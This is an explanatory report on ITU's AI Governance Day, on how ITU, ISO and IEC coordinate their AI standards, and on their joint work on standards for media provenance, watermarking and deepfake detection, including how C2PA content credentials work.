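# ITU AI Governance Day and the Coordination of International AI Standards

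## AI Governance Day and the bodies that write international standards

On 29 May 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, held the first AI Governance Day, subtitled "From Principles to Implementation", in Geneva. Governments, companies and international bodies had already published many principles for artificial intelligence, such as safety, fairness and transparency, and the organisers wanted to discuss how to carry them out. One of the main answers was technical standards, which are published documents in which experts agree on how to build, describe or test something. ITU writes them, as do the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the three have since been trying to coordinate their work on AI.

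According to *AI Governance Day* (2024), ITU's report published after the event, about 200 senior people from governments, companies, universities, international organisations and civil society attended an invitation-only meeting in the morning. Panels open to the public followed in the afternoon. Before the event, ITU (2024) had announced that ministers and regulators from over 70 governments would attend, nearly half of them from developing countries. The AI for Good Global Summit, ITU's annual conference on the uses of AI for development, took place over the next two days.

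ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin wrote in the foreword to *AI Governance Day* that 85% of the member states that responded to an ITU survey had no AI regulation. But China had set up a registry of algorithms in 2022, the US president had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 (his successor revoked it in January 2025), and the European Union's AI Act was about to enter into force.

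The report describes what ITU called the "AI governance paradox", in which regulation lags behind technology, but the tools for monitoring, checking and controlling AI systems also lag behind what regulators need. For example, a legislature can require a hiring system to be unbiased before anyone has agreed how to measure its bias. At the session on implementation, participants discussed using standards to measure whether a governance framework is working in practice, though ITU conceded that current technical methods are often not good enough for this. This limits what standards can do, because a standards committee can only write down a method that somebody has already worked out. The report discusses the oversight of computing power in some detail, on the grounds that computing power is easier to quantify than data or algorithms.

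According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Bogdan-Martin drew three requirements for any AI governance effort from the morning's talks: technical standards, core UN values and capacity building. She said that ITU had published or was developing over 200 AI-related standards, and that more were necessary. In her foreword, she wrote that the discussions had set the stage for "actionable, enforceable technical standards". "Enforceable" is an overstatement, because ITU cannot make anyone follow a standard.

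Participants also made many suggestions, which ITU's *AI Governance Day* lists. Some wanted to use the established processes of IEC, ISO and ITU. Others wanted to offer both third-party certification and self-certification, to make developers responsible for proving safety, or to make sure that users know when they are interacting with AI. Nobody negotiated or adopted these suggestions. The report is ITU's account of a day's discussion that it hosted, and ITU itself writes standards.

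### Principle, law, standard and conformity assessment

The principle that people should be able to tell when media is AI-generated is closely related to the suggestion about users. It states an aim but leaves open who must do what. A law makes someone responsible for meeting that aim. For example, a parliament might require every company that offers an image generator to mark its pictures, and fine the companies that do not.

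The company's engineers still do not know what to build, and a standard can specify it. An international standard is a technical document that an international body publishes after its members agree on it by consensus. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For the image generator, a standard could define where in the file the software records the picture's origin, what the record contains, how to sign it cryptographically so that later tampering shows, and how a web browser should read it.

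Conformity assessment is the testing, auditing or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. For example, a laboratory might generate a thousand pictures and check the files for valid records. A company can do this work itself, which is called self-certification, or pay an outside body to do it.

A law can refer to a standard so that legislators do not have to write file formats into the statute, and a regulator can then accept a certificate as evidence of compliance. But if a social network strips out the record of a picture's origin when a user uploads it, viewers still cannot tell whether AI generated the picture, even if the generator passed every test.

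Speed is another difficulty. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, argued at the 2024 event that technology moves too fast for people to wait for treaties, according to ITU's news story about the day. Standards can be quicker than treaties, but the process for making them is not designed for speed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) describes standards bodies as voluntary, rules-based organisations whose procedures take the time needed to gather contributions from many kinds of stakeholder and reach consensus.

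### ITU, ISO and IEC

According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told the 2024 audience that the three bodies consider themselves "sister organizations". The three bodies have rather different members.

| Body | Founded | Members | Who votes | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 1865 | 194 states, plus over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | States, one vote each, at its governing conferences | Telecommunications, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and other digital technologies |
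| IEC | 1906 | National committees, one per country | National committees, on draft standards | Electrical and electronic technology |
| ISO | 1947 | National standards bodies, one per country | National standards bodies, on draft standards | Most other subjects, from food safety to management |

A national standards body can be a government agency, like the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards, or a private non-profit organisation, like the American National Standards Institute. A ministry that wants a say in ISO may therefore have to work through another organisation, whereas in ITU the state is the member. Companies can join ITU directly and help draft its standards, but in ISO and IEC their experts normally take part through a national delegation.

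These bodies can reach consensus without unanimity. Under the rules ISO and IEC share, a draft standard passes the main voting stage if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

ISO and IEC draft AI standards together in subcommittee 42 of their joint technical committee on information technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42). ITU has no vote there and writes its own AI standards in ITU-T, the part of the agency responsible for technical standards. Different people therefore vote on the two sets of international standards, which can easily cover the same subjects.

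The World Standards Cooperation exists partly to deal with that. The leaders of ITU, ISO and IEC set it up in 2001 as a standing partnership to coordinate their work, and it does not approve standards of its own. *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world* (Onoe, 2024), by the director of ITU's standardisation bureau, calls the three organisations the leading developers of international technical standards. The ICC also counts the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute among the prominent bodies in information technology, so an understanding among ITU, ISO and IEC does not cover the whole field.

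### What the UN asked for in the Global Digital Compact

Four months after AI Governance Day, in September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, at a UN summit in New York. A year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it the first universal agreement on AI governance. In the compact, governments called on standards organisations to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.

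The UN's call was a request that it had no power to enforce. ITU is a UN agency, but ISO and IEC are independent organisations that answer to their own members. The three bodies responded quickly. On 14 October 2024 they announced an International AI Standards Summit for 2025, which they described as a direct response to the UN's call, The Auditor (2024) reported. Onoe listed two further joint efforts that month: a collaboration on standards for AI and multimedia authenticity, which ITU had first announced in May, and a database of AI standards.

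The unusual part of the request concerns human rights. Engineers have long experience of making devices interoperable, but it is much less clear how a technical committee should decide whether a file format upholds human rights, and the members voting on it may disagree about what those rights require.

### From AI Governance Day to the UN Global Dialogue

ITU had planned another AI Governance Day for July 2025, but the governance meeting it held on 10 July, at that year's AI for Good summit, was called the AI Governance Dialogue. The co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, summarized it in ten points, the eighth of which was "Standards and Safety Tools". Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, called technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols "foundational" and wanted them to be evidence-based and able to adapt as the technology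 changes. The statement went a little beyond the 2024 summary, in which Bogdan-Martin had named only standards, by adding benchmarks and audit protocols as means of checking. It was the co-chairs' own summary and did not commit any government to anything.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, setting up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The Global Digital Compact had already committed governments to creating such a forum. The resolution scheduled the first session alongside ITU's summit in Geneva, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered the ten points from July as possible input to the Dialogue.

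The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. ITU shares the Dialogue's secretariat with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and with the UN's envoy for digital technologies. The envoy and the heads of ITU and UNESCO appeared together at the opening ceremony, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript.

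A separate AI Governance Day probably no longer exists. ITU's round-up of the week, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), describes the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a long-running UN forum on digital development, but it neither mentions an AI Governance Day nor announces an end to the event. The Dialogue has most likely absorbed it, since the Dialogue met in the same city beside the same summit and ITU helped run it. The important change is in who gave the mandate, since ITU convened the 2024 day itself, while UN member states ordered the Dialogue by resolution.

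### What the 2026 Dialogue said about standards

Speakers in Geneva often used the word "standards", but they did not always mean technical standards. According to the United Nations press service, Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate their risks, and said that systems with global reach must meet "standards worthy of global trust". He seems to have meant a level of safety rather than a numbered document from ISO or ITU.

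The co-chairs of the whole Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. They saw emerging convergence in four areas: the promise and wider implications of AI, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The abstract on the UN Innovation Network's page, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, does not list technical standards by name among the four. Its closest reference is a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

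The 7 July session on safe and trustworthy AI was more concrete. Its co-chair Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, said the world "does not need more AI principles" and instead needs a common way to prove that people are implementing the ones it has, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Costa Rica proposed that before the 2027 meeting countries agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of evaluating AI in many languages. Countries could later recognise one another's tests, audits and certificates.

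Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys explained to the same session why even the first item is hard. Infosys, which operates in many countries, had tried to use AI to match requirements across different rules and standards, but the attempt failed on words like "transparency". Ahmed said that transparency in ISO's standards means a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act a company must supply evidence such as system logs. The broad intent is the same, but an engineer who satisfies one requirement has not necessarily satisfied the other. His remedy was to map the individual controls, two or three levels below the principle.

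Speakers also disagreed about how much of AI governance should be common across countries. An official of the EU's data protection authority wanted basic safety and ethical rules for AI to apply everywhere, just as the same civil aviation safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry warned that a single standard could sink to the lowest common denominator. Brazil's delegate said compatible approaches must leave states free to regulate in their own way. France wanted UN organisations to take a leading part in drawing up common safety and security standards. Unlike aviation rules, which rest on a treaty and on national authorities that can ground an aircraft, AI standards have no such backing at the international level.

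Two months later the session's co-chairs narrowed their request. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) asked the UN for a common reference baseline for safety, built from existing international commitments and the standards of ISO and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that engineers already use. They did not ask for a new standards body. Rebecca Finlay heads the non-profit Partnership on AI.

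Any such baseline would need wide political agreement. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder for countries to agree on anything substantial. He expects the next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to work towards common understandings on priority areas. They will have two days to do this, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

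## How ITU makes AI standards and coordinates them with ISO and IEC

ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. They are drafted and approved by study groups, which are standing committees that each cover one technical area, such as security or multimedia. ITU staff organise the meetings, but the members, both governments and companies, do the writing.

### From a first idea to an approved Recommendation

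Work on a new subject often begins in a focus group, a temporary group that experts can join even if their employers are not ITU members. A focus group collects examples, agrees on terms and writes reports, but it cannot approve a standard. It passes its reports to its parent study group, which decides what to do with them.

The formal work starts when a member proposes a document to a study group. If the group agrees, the proposal becomes a work item with an editor. Members then send written contributions, which the editor works into a draft over several meetings. An item that stops receiving contributions goes stale. Study Group 11, which deals with network signalling and testing, started 29 new work items at its July 2026 meeting in Geneva, which 196 delegates from 42 countries attended, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026). The group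 had no stale items, though several were within three to six months of becoming stale.

A finished draft can then take one of two routes. The usual one is the alternative approval process, which is meant for purely technical documents. The study group "consents" to the draft, and ITU posts the text online for four weeks. If members point out only typing errors or nothing at all, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If there are substantive comments, the experts try to resolve them, and the new text either goes online for another three weeks or returns to the study group. Both governments and companies that belong to ITU can comment.

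The traditional approval process is slower and gives governments more control. Study groups use it for drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as rules on telephone numbering. The study group first "determines" that the draft is mature. ITU then gives governments at least three months to say whether the study group may consider approving it at its next meeting, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. At that meeting, the delegations can approve the draft only if no member state opposes it.

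In July 2026, Study Group 11 put 17 drafts through the alternative approval process and two through the traditional one. The summary identifies only one of the 17, Q.4181, as AI-related. It is a protocol that uses AI analysis to help manage energy efficiency in 5G and later networks.

At the same meeting in July, the study group did not approve Q.5057, a draft unrelated to AI. It set out technical requirements for a global registry of the numbers that identify individual mobile phones, which network operators can use to block stolen or counterfeit handsets. ITU had opened the consultation with governments on 1 April. It gave no reason for the outcome in its summary, so it is unclear whether too few governments had supported the draft in the consultation or someone had objected at the meeting.

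Possible reasons, guessed from the subject, are that whoever runs such a registry would hold data on phones in every country and that the mobile industry's own association already keeps a database of these numbers.

ITU keeps a public list of laboratories that companies can use to test products against a Recommendation. The list covers all of ITU's subjects, not only AI, and had 16 laboratories on 1 July 2026.

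### What ITU's AI standards are about

At AI Governance Day, ITU reported having more than 200 AI standards. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General submitted to ITU's Council that March, puts the number at over 470.

The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the newer one covers "AI standards and related publications in development or published". The related publications probably include study groups' technical reports and supplements, which give background or guidance and are not standards. Some of the drafts may never be approved. ITU does not break the figure down, so the number of finished AI Recommendations could be well below 470.

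The report does describe the AI work of eight study groups:

| Study group | Field | AI work that ITU describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network operation | Tools for using AI in 5G networks and in network management |
| 5 | Environment | A standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems |
| 11 | Signalling and testing | AI for testing and optimising networks, and ways to monitor AI models |
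| 12 | Quality of service | Machine learning that predicts call and connection quality |
| 13 | Future networks | Load balancing, generative AI in telecoms, communication between AI agents |
| 17 | Security | Security threats, trust frameworks and identity management for AI agents |
| 20 | Smart cities | AI for cities and communities |
| 21 | Multimedia | Image compression with AI, and AI in robots and other physical machines |

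Half of these groups (2, 11, 12 and 13) work mainly on running, testing or measuring telecommunications networks. Only Study Group 17 focuses its AI work mainly on security, although Study Group 13 also works on agents. The report gives the number of AI-related Recommendations only for Study Group 21, which has more than 150. If ITU counted these the same way it counted the total, multimedia makes up about a third of the portfolio.

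In a 2024 keynote, ITU's Frederic Werner listed Recommendations on saving energy in 5G radio networks with AI, on processing work orders, and on using robots to patrol telecoms networks. A more recent Recommendation, Q.4081, describes how operators can monitor the AI systems that manage traffic and detect faults in their networks. ITU approved it in January 2026, according to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*. The models in these systems learned from past data, so operators need to know whether they remain accurate as conditions change.

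ITU's AI standards are useful engineering, and the method in Q.4081 may well interest people outside telecoms. But most of them deal with networks and media, and have little to do with the principles that governments discussed at AI Governance Day. A regulator who wants to know whether a hiring system is fair will not find much help in them.

### The focus group on AI agents

ITU's newest AI project, the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, is closer to those concerns. ITU launched it on 9 July 2026 at the AI for Good summit. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user with some independence, such as making a payment. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group arose from worry that agents can impersonate people and make decisions that nobody authorised.

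*New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (Davison, 2026) reports that the group plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity systems, ways for different systems to read each other's digital credentials, security benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, and a roadmap for later standards. The group, whose parent is Study Group 17, scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027.

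Amir Banifatemi, a co-chair, separates an agent's identity from its trustworthiness, meaning how people can expect it to behave. Identity looks easier to establish. If a bank receives a payment order from an agent, a signed credential could show whose agent it is and how much it may spend, and engineers already know how to build such credentials. It is much harder to test whether the agent will stay within its instructions in a situation nobody foresaw.

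Any Recommendation based on the focus group's work is probably at least two years away, since the study group would still have to open a work item, draft the text and approve it. Some standards on agents could arrive sooner, because Study Group 17 was already drafting them before the focus group existed. A standard that settles who may issue identities to agents would have regulatory implications, so it could need the traditional approval process, in which one government can block it.

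### Joint texts and letters between committees

ISO and IEC are also interested in AI agents, security and risk, and their joint subcommittee, SC 42, writes general AI standards without ITU. Besides AMAS, their forum on media authenticity, the three bodies have several ways to keep their work from overlapping or conflicting.

The most binding form of coordination is a common text. Experts from ITU-T and from a joint ISO and IEC committee draft a single document, which each side approves under its own rules and publishes under its own number. They have written image and video compression standards this way for decades. A recent example is JPEG AI, in which one neural network compresses a picture and another rebuilds it. Rival versions would be nearly useless, because a phone made by one company has to open pictures from another company's phone.

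A common text removes duplication completely, but it takes a lot of work because two sets of members have to agree on every line and every revision. It suits a file format, where having two would hurt everybody. There is less pressure to agree on something like a method for assessing the risks of an AI system, because two methods can coexist without causing visible problems.

Committees routinely coordinate through liaison statements, letters in which one committee informs another about its work or asks for comments. At its July 2026 meeting, Study Group 11 agreed to send 58. These statements take little effort and can reveal overlapping work early, but the receiving committee can note one and take no further action.

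### The AI Standards Exchange Database

In July 2025 ITU, ISO, IEC and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) launched a shared database of AI standards with over 700 entries. Bilel Jamoussi of ITU presented it at that year's AI for Good summit, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). Users can search by keyword, filter by industry, and see whether a standard is in force or still in development. In the demonstration, a search for AI in health returned three IEEE standards. Each organization enters its own documents, and the four planned a joint steering committee to run the database. By March 2026 it had over 800 entries, according to ITU.

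That total is hard to reconcile with ITU's own count of over 470 AI standards and related publications. If the database included all of them, ITU alone would account for more than half of the entries. The two counts probably use different criteria for what an AI standard is.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the launch panel that the growing number of standards often confuses governments and companies, and that some standards might overlap or be unfit for purpose. He wanted the bodies to meet regularly, discuss how people were implementing the standards, and reduce the overlap.

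With the database, an official drafting a rule on medical AI can find existing standards in a few minutes instead of searching several websites. But if two standards cover the same subject, the official still has to work out which is better, and none of the standards bodies can make another withdraw one. The database also doesn't show whether anyone uses a standard.

### The summits and the Seoul Statement

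The leaders of the three bodies also meet at the International AI Standards Summit. The 2025 summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December. On the opening day, ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later put attendance at about 270 people from 49 countries.

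ITU counts Seoul as the second summit, while others call it the first. Both counts are defensible, and they differ in whether they include an October 2024 event in New Delhi, which ITU organised in partnership with ISO and IEC during its own standardisation assembly. All three bodies organised the Seoul summit together as a separate event, at the invitation of the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards.

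The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which ITU, ISO and IEC made four commitments:

1. To "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development", which means considering the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself.
2. To deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other.
3. To strengthen an inclusive community of different stakeholders that develops and applies AI standards.
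4. To improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity building.

The first commitment could change the content of standards. A purely technical standard for a face recognition system might specify how to measure its error rate, while a socio-technical one might also cover what a police officer should do after receiving a match. The second commitment is more cautious than the Global Digital Compact, which had called for AI standards that uphold human rights, whereas the three bodies promised to better understand the relationship between standards and human rights.

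The statement has no deadlines, names no particular standards and sets no measure of success. None of its four commitments requires the bodies to divide up the work, write more common texts or avoid publishing competing standards, which is surprising given how much the three organisations' work overlaps.

In its March 2026 report to its Council, ITU noted the summit's adoption of the statement and described the summits as annual, but reported no specific action on any of the commitments. The report came four months after the summit, which is a short time in standards work, so the lack of reported action is weak evidence of neglect.

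### The dispute over ITU's mandate

Some governments would like less overlap for a different reason: they want ITU to do less. ITU's basic instructions on AI are in Resolution 214, which governments adopted in Bucharest in 2022 at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the meeting that sets ITU's direction every four years. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), the text of the resolution, tells ITU to act "within its mandate and core competencies". Under the resolution, ITU should continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as AI that makes networks more efficient, and help create networks on which people can run AI.

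The scope of ITU's work on AI depends heavily on how broadly "ICTs" is read. The term could cover only networks and the equipment attached to them, which would easily include a Recommendation on saving energy in 5G, or it could cover almost anything with software in it, including an agent that makes payments. The resolution does not list standards among ITU's tasks, but it tells ITU to continue its existing work, which included standards. It also notes that other bodies, including the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC, are already developing AI standards.

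Governments have since proposed different roles for ITU-T in AI standards. Before ITU-T's assembly in New Delhi, *Draft new resolution* by Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) proposed standards work on AI "in support of telecommunications/ICT". The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group of governments, made a common proposal with a Chinese delegate as lead contact. Its title, listed in APT's *New Res (AI)*, says it aims to ensure AI "safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications and ICTs. Both proposals kept to ITU's field, but the first treats AI as a tool for better networks, while the second would have ITU-T set requirements for the AI itself.

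The EU took a cautious line before the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha in November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which ministers approved on 8 June, called for an ITU that focuses on its mandate and avoids duplicating other organisations' work. On AI, it supported ITU's role "within its mandate" in working with other UN agencies on beneficial uses, giving the AI for Good summits as an example. It supported inclusive ICT standards but did not ask ITU for AI standards in particular. It also called for no nominal growth in the unit that determines governments' contributions to ITU, while ITU's secretariat was requesting more money for AI.

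The United States went much further. It had begun in March by asking for no change to ITU's founding treaties (United States, *Proposals for the work of the Conference*, 2026). Its later proposal for Resolution 214 would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and barred ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece on CircleID by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The new name came from President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026).

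The United States had itself proposed much of the original resolution in 2022, together with Canada and alongside a European draft. The Doha conference received five other proposals to amend it, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all five modest.

The American prohibition would probably have had little effect on most of ITU's Recommendations, because a protocol for 5G networks is hard to describe as governance or ethics. It would have affected other activities more, such as ITU's course in which officials draft five-year AI governance plans, its advice to countries on national AI strategies, and its role in the shared secretariat of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The new focus group on agents, which is open to specialists in law and regulation, might also have been at risk.

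Governments reached consensus at an ITU conference in Doha on 27 November. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal results, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. One agreed priority is to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI and to support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). This priority also includes helping developing countries build AI skills.

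This names standards explicitly, unlike the list of tasks in the 2022 resolution, and so gives ITU-T a somewhat firmer basis for its AI work. The stated purpose is still to improve ICTs, which is close to the narrow reading of the mandate. The priority leaves out governance, regulation and ethics, but the 2022 resolution did not assign ITU any work on those either, so the omission is little evidence of what happened to the American proposal. CircleID reported that ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day of the conference and restricted them to authorised users. The exact wording will matter most to Study Group 17 and its focus group, whose work on agents goes furthest beyond networks.

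## Joint work on standards for authentic and AI-generated media

ITU already works closely with ISO and IEC on ways to tell where a picture, video or recording came from and whether AI made it. On 31 May 2024, two days after AI Governance Day, ITU held a workshop on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that imitate real people or events. The workshop report, *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI*, records an agreement to set up a standards collaboration that ITU would convene under the World Standards Cooperation. This became the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS).

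### What AMAS does

ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* gives AMAS four objectives: to provide a forum for standards bodies, to map existing technical standards, to identify where new ones are needed, and to support governments' policies. It divides the work into three strands. The technical strand covers the mapping and the search for gaps, the policy strand covers discussions with governments about how their rules fit the standards, and the communication strand covers informing governments, companies and the public about the results.

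AMAS decides by consensus at its meetings what advice to give, but it does not write standards. If it finds a gap, a committee in ITU, ISO, IEC or elsewhere must take up the work under its own procedures, and no committee is obliged to accept the advice. This is much weaker than a common text, but it lets AMAS include organisations outside the three bodies. That matters because an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), developed the best-known standard for recording where media came from.

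C2PA helps manage AMAS, together with ITU, ISO, IEC, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the committee behind the JPEG image format. The terms of reference open participation to standards bodies and industry consortia, though ITU's workshop report had also invited governments and companies. In practice, AMAS seems to follow the report's broader invitation. Its chair, Alessandra Sala of the picture agency Shutterstock, lists Adobe, Microsoft, a Chinese government think tank and the human rights organisation Witness among those involved (Sala, in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*).

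According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* page, Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, who chairs JPEG, lead the technical strand. Adobe sits on C2PA's steering committee, so both leaders come from organisations with major standards on the map of standards they oversee. They know the subject very well but are hardly neutral about which standards should prevail.

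### Provenance, watermarking and detection

AMAS deals with three main ways of telling authentic media from AI-generated media. Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. A watermark is a pattern that software hides in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixel brightness, which people cannot see but a matching program can find. Detection software looks for traces that AI generators tend to leave and estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered the content. It works without any help from whoever made the file.

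| Method | A positive result shows | A negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | That an identified signer vouched for certain statements about this file, and that the file has not changed since | Very little, because most files have no record |
| Watermark | That the content probably passed through a tool that adds this mark | Very little, because many tools add no mark and heavy editing can destroy one |
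| Detection | That the content resembles the AI-made media on which the detector's makers trained it | That it does not, though a newer generator may have made it |

None of these methods can establish that what a picture seems to show really happened. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, therefore tells journalists not to treat such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

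### How a C2PA record works

C2PA calls its records Content Credentials. *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025), AMAS's first policy paper, reports that C2PA had more than 300 members in 2025 and that its steering committee included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard.

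1. The camera writes statements about the file, such as its own model and the time. Other software can add what it edited, and an image generator can state that AI made the picture. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) lists the camera, the software and any AI tools among the details that a record can hold.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the picture and puts it in the record. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. This ties the statements to one particular picture, so nobody can move them to another without the mismatch showing.
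3. The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. It attaches a certificate that names the signer and contains the matching public key.
4. When a reader opens the picture, the reader's software calculates the hash again and compares the two. It uses the public key to check the signature, and then checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

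If an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, the editing program adds a new record with its own statement, hash and signature and keeps the camera's record as part of the history.

The last check is essential because a forger can easily create a pair of keys and sign a fake with a mathematically correct signature. The same problem arises with H.MMAUTH, a draft ITU Recommendation for signing video, which requires the viewer to obtain the public key through an independent route, such as a trusted third party. So somebody has to decide who belongs on the list. Buttle and Parokkil point out that there is no generally accepted global framework for digital identity, which makes it hard to verify people and organisations across borders.

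A valid record does not prove that the content is true. The photographer could have staged the scene, or pointed the camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood, and the camera would still sign the file correctly. Someone could also post a genuine, signed picture of a 2019 flood as news from this week. Buttle and Parokkil call this "malinformation", factual material used out of context to cause harm. A careful reader could notice the date in the record, but the signature check will not reject the post. And if a thief extracts a camera's private key, they can use it to sign a false record.

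A missing record does not prove that content is false, either. Most existing pictures predate the standard, many cameras and phones do not support it, and taking a screenshot or uploading to a social network can remove the record. Someone filming police violence may also remove it deliberately, because it could identify them.

C2PA has a partial remedy for lost records called Durable Content Credentials. The publisher adds a watermark to the picture and stores the picture's fingerprint, a code that stays similar when the picture is resized or compressed. Software can then use either to find the lost record in a database. This helps only if the publisher took these steps beforehand and the reader's software is set up to search the right database.

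In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Mounir Ibrahim (2026) argues that authentication during capture can verify a picture's origin, its key metadata and whether anyone has altered it, though he concedes that it is "not a silver bullet". Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication technology and belongs to C2PA. His view seems right to me, as the technology is probably most useful for helping honest people show that their material is genuine. It does much less to expose dishonest people, who can leave the record out.

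### JPEG Trust and the ISO versions

JPEG Trust, a standard from the joint ISO and IEC committee responsible for JPEG, builds on C2PA's records and adds a way to judge them. Software collects "trust indicators" from a file, such as who signed it and whether AI edited it, and compares them with a "trust profile", a set of conditions that the user chooses. For example, a newspaper's profile might require a signature from a known camera maker and allow cropping but no generative editing, while an advertising agency's might accept AI-made pictures if somebody has declared them. The same file can pass under one profile and fail under another.

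By July 2025, JPEG Trust and the C2PA specification had reached different stages in the ISO system. The Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, a bilingual edition of AMAS's first technical paper, lists the core part of JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617-1:2025) as published, with a second edition in progress. Work on a catalogue of trust profiles was under way, and a part on watermarking had only just begun. C2PA had already published its own specification, but the ISO version, ISO 22144, was still a committee draft, which comes before the main vote of national bodies. It has probably advanced since then, as Buttle and Parokkil wrote that ISO was speeding it up.

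### Why a detector's accuracy can mislead

Detection is attractive because it needs no cooperation from the person who made the file, but its results are easy to misread, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a news site receives 10,000 pictures and videos, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 synthetic items, but also 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 16% of the 590 flagged items are synthetic, so an editor who rejected them all would discard about five real items for every synthetic one.

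This happens because synthetic items are rare in the example. If half of the 10,000 items were synthetic, the same detector would flag 4,750 synthetic items and 250 real ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. With only 100 synthetic items, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct. The detector is better at clearing material, because only five of the 9,410 items it does not flag are synthetic.

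A detection standard that only required "95% accuracy" would be nearly useless. A useful standard must specify how to measure missed fakes and false alarms separately, at the same sensitivity setting, and require suppliers to state how reliable a flag is when different shares of the content are synthetic. It must also specify the test material, including the generators, the kinds of real media and the amount of compression, because a detector that does well on clean files can do much worse on a clip that people have forwarded several times. Test results need an expiry date because generators change quickly. The standard must also define "synthetic", since many genuine photographs now contain some AI editing.

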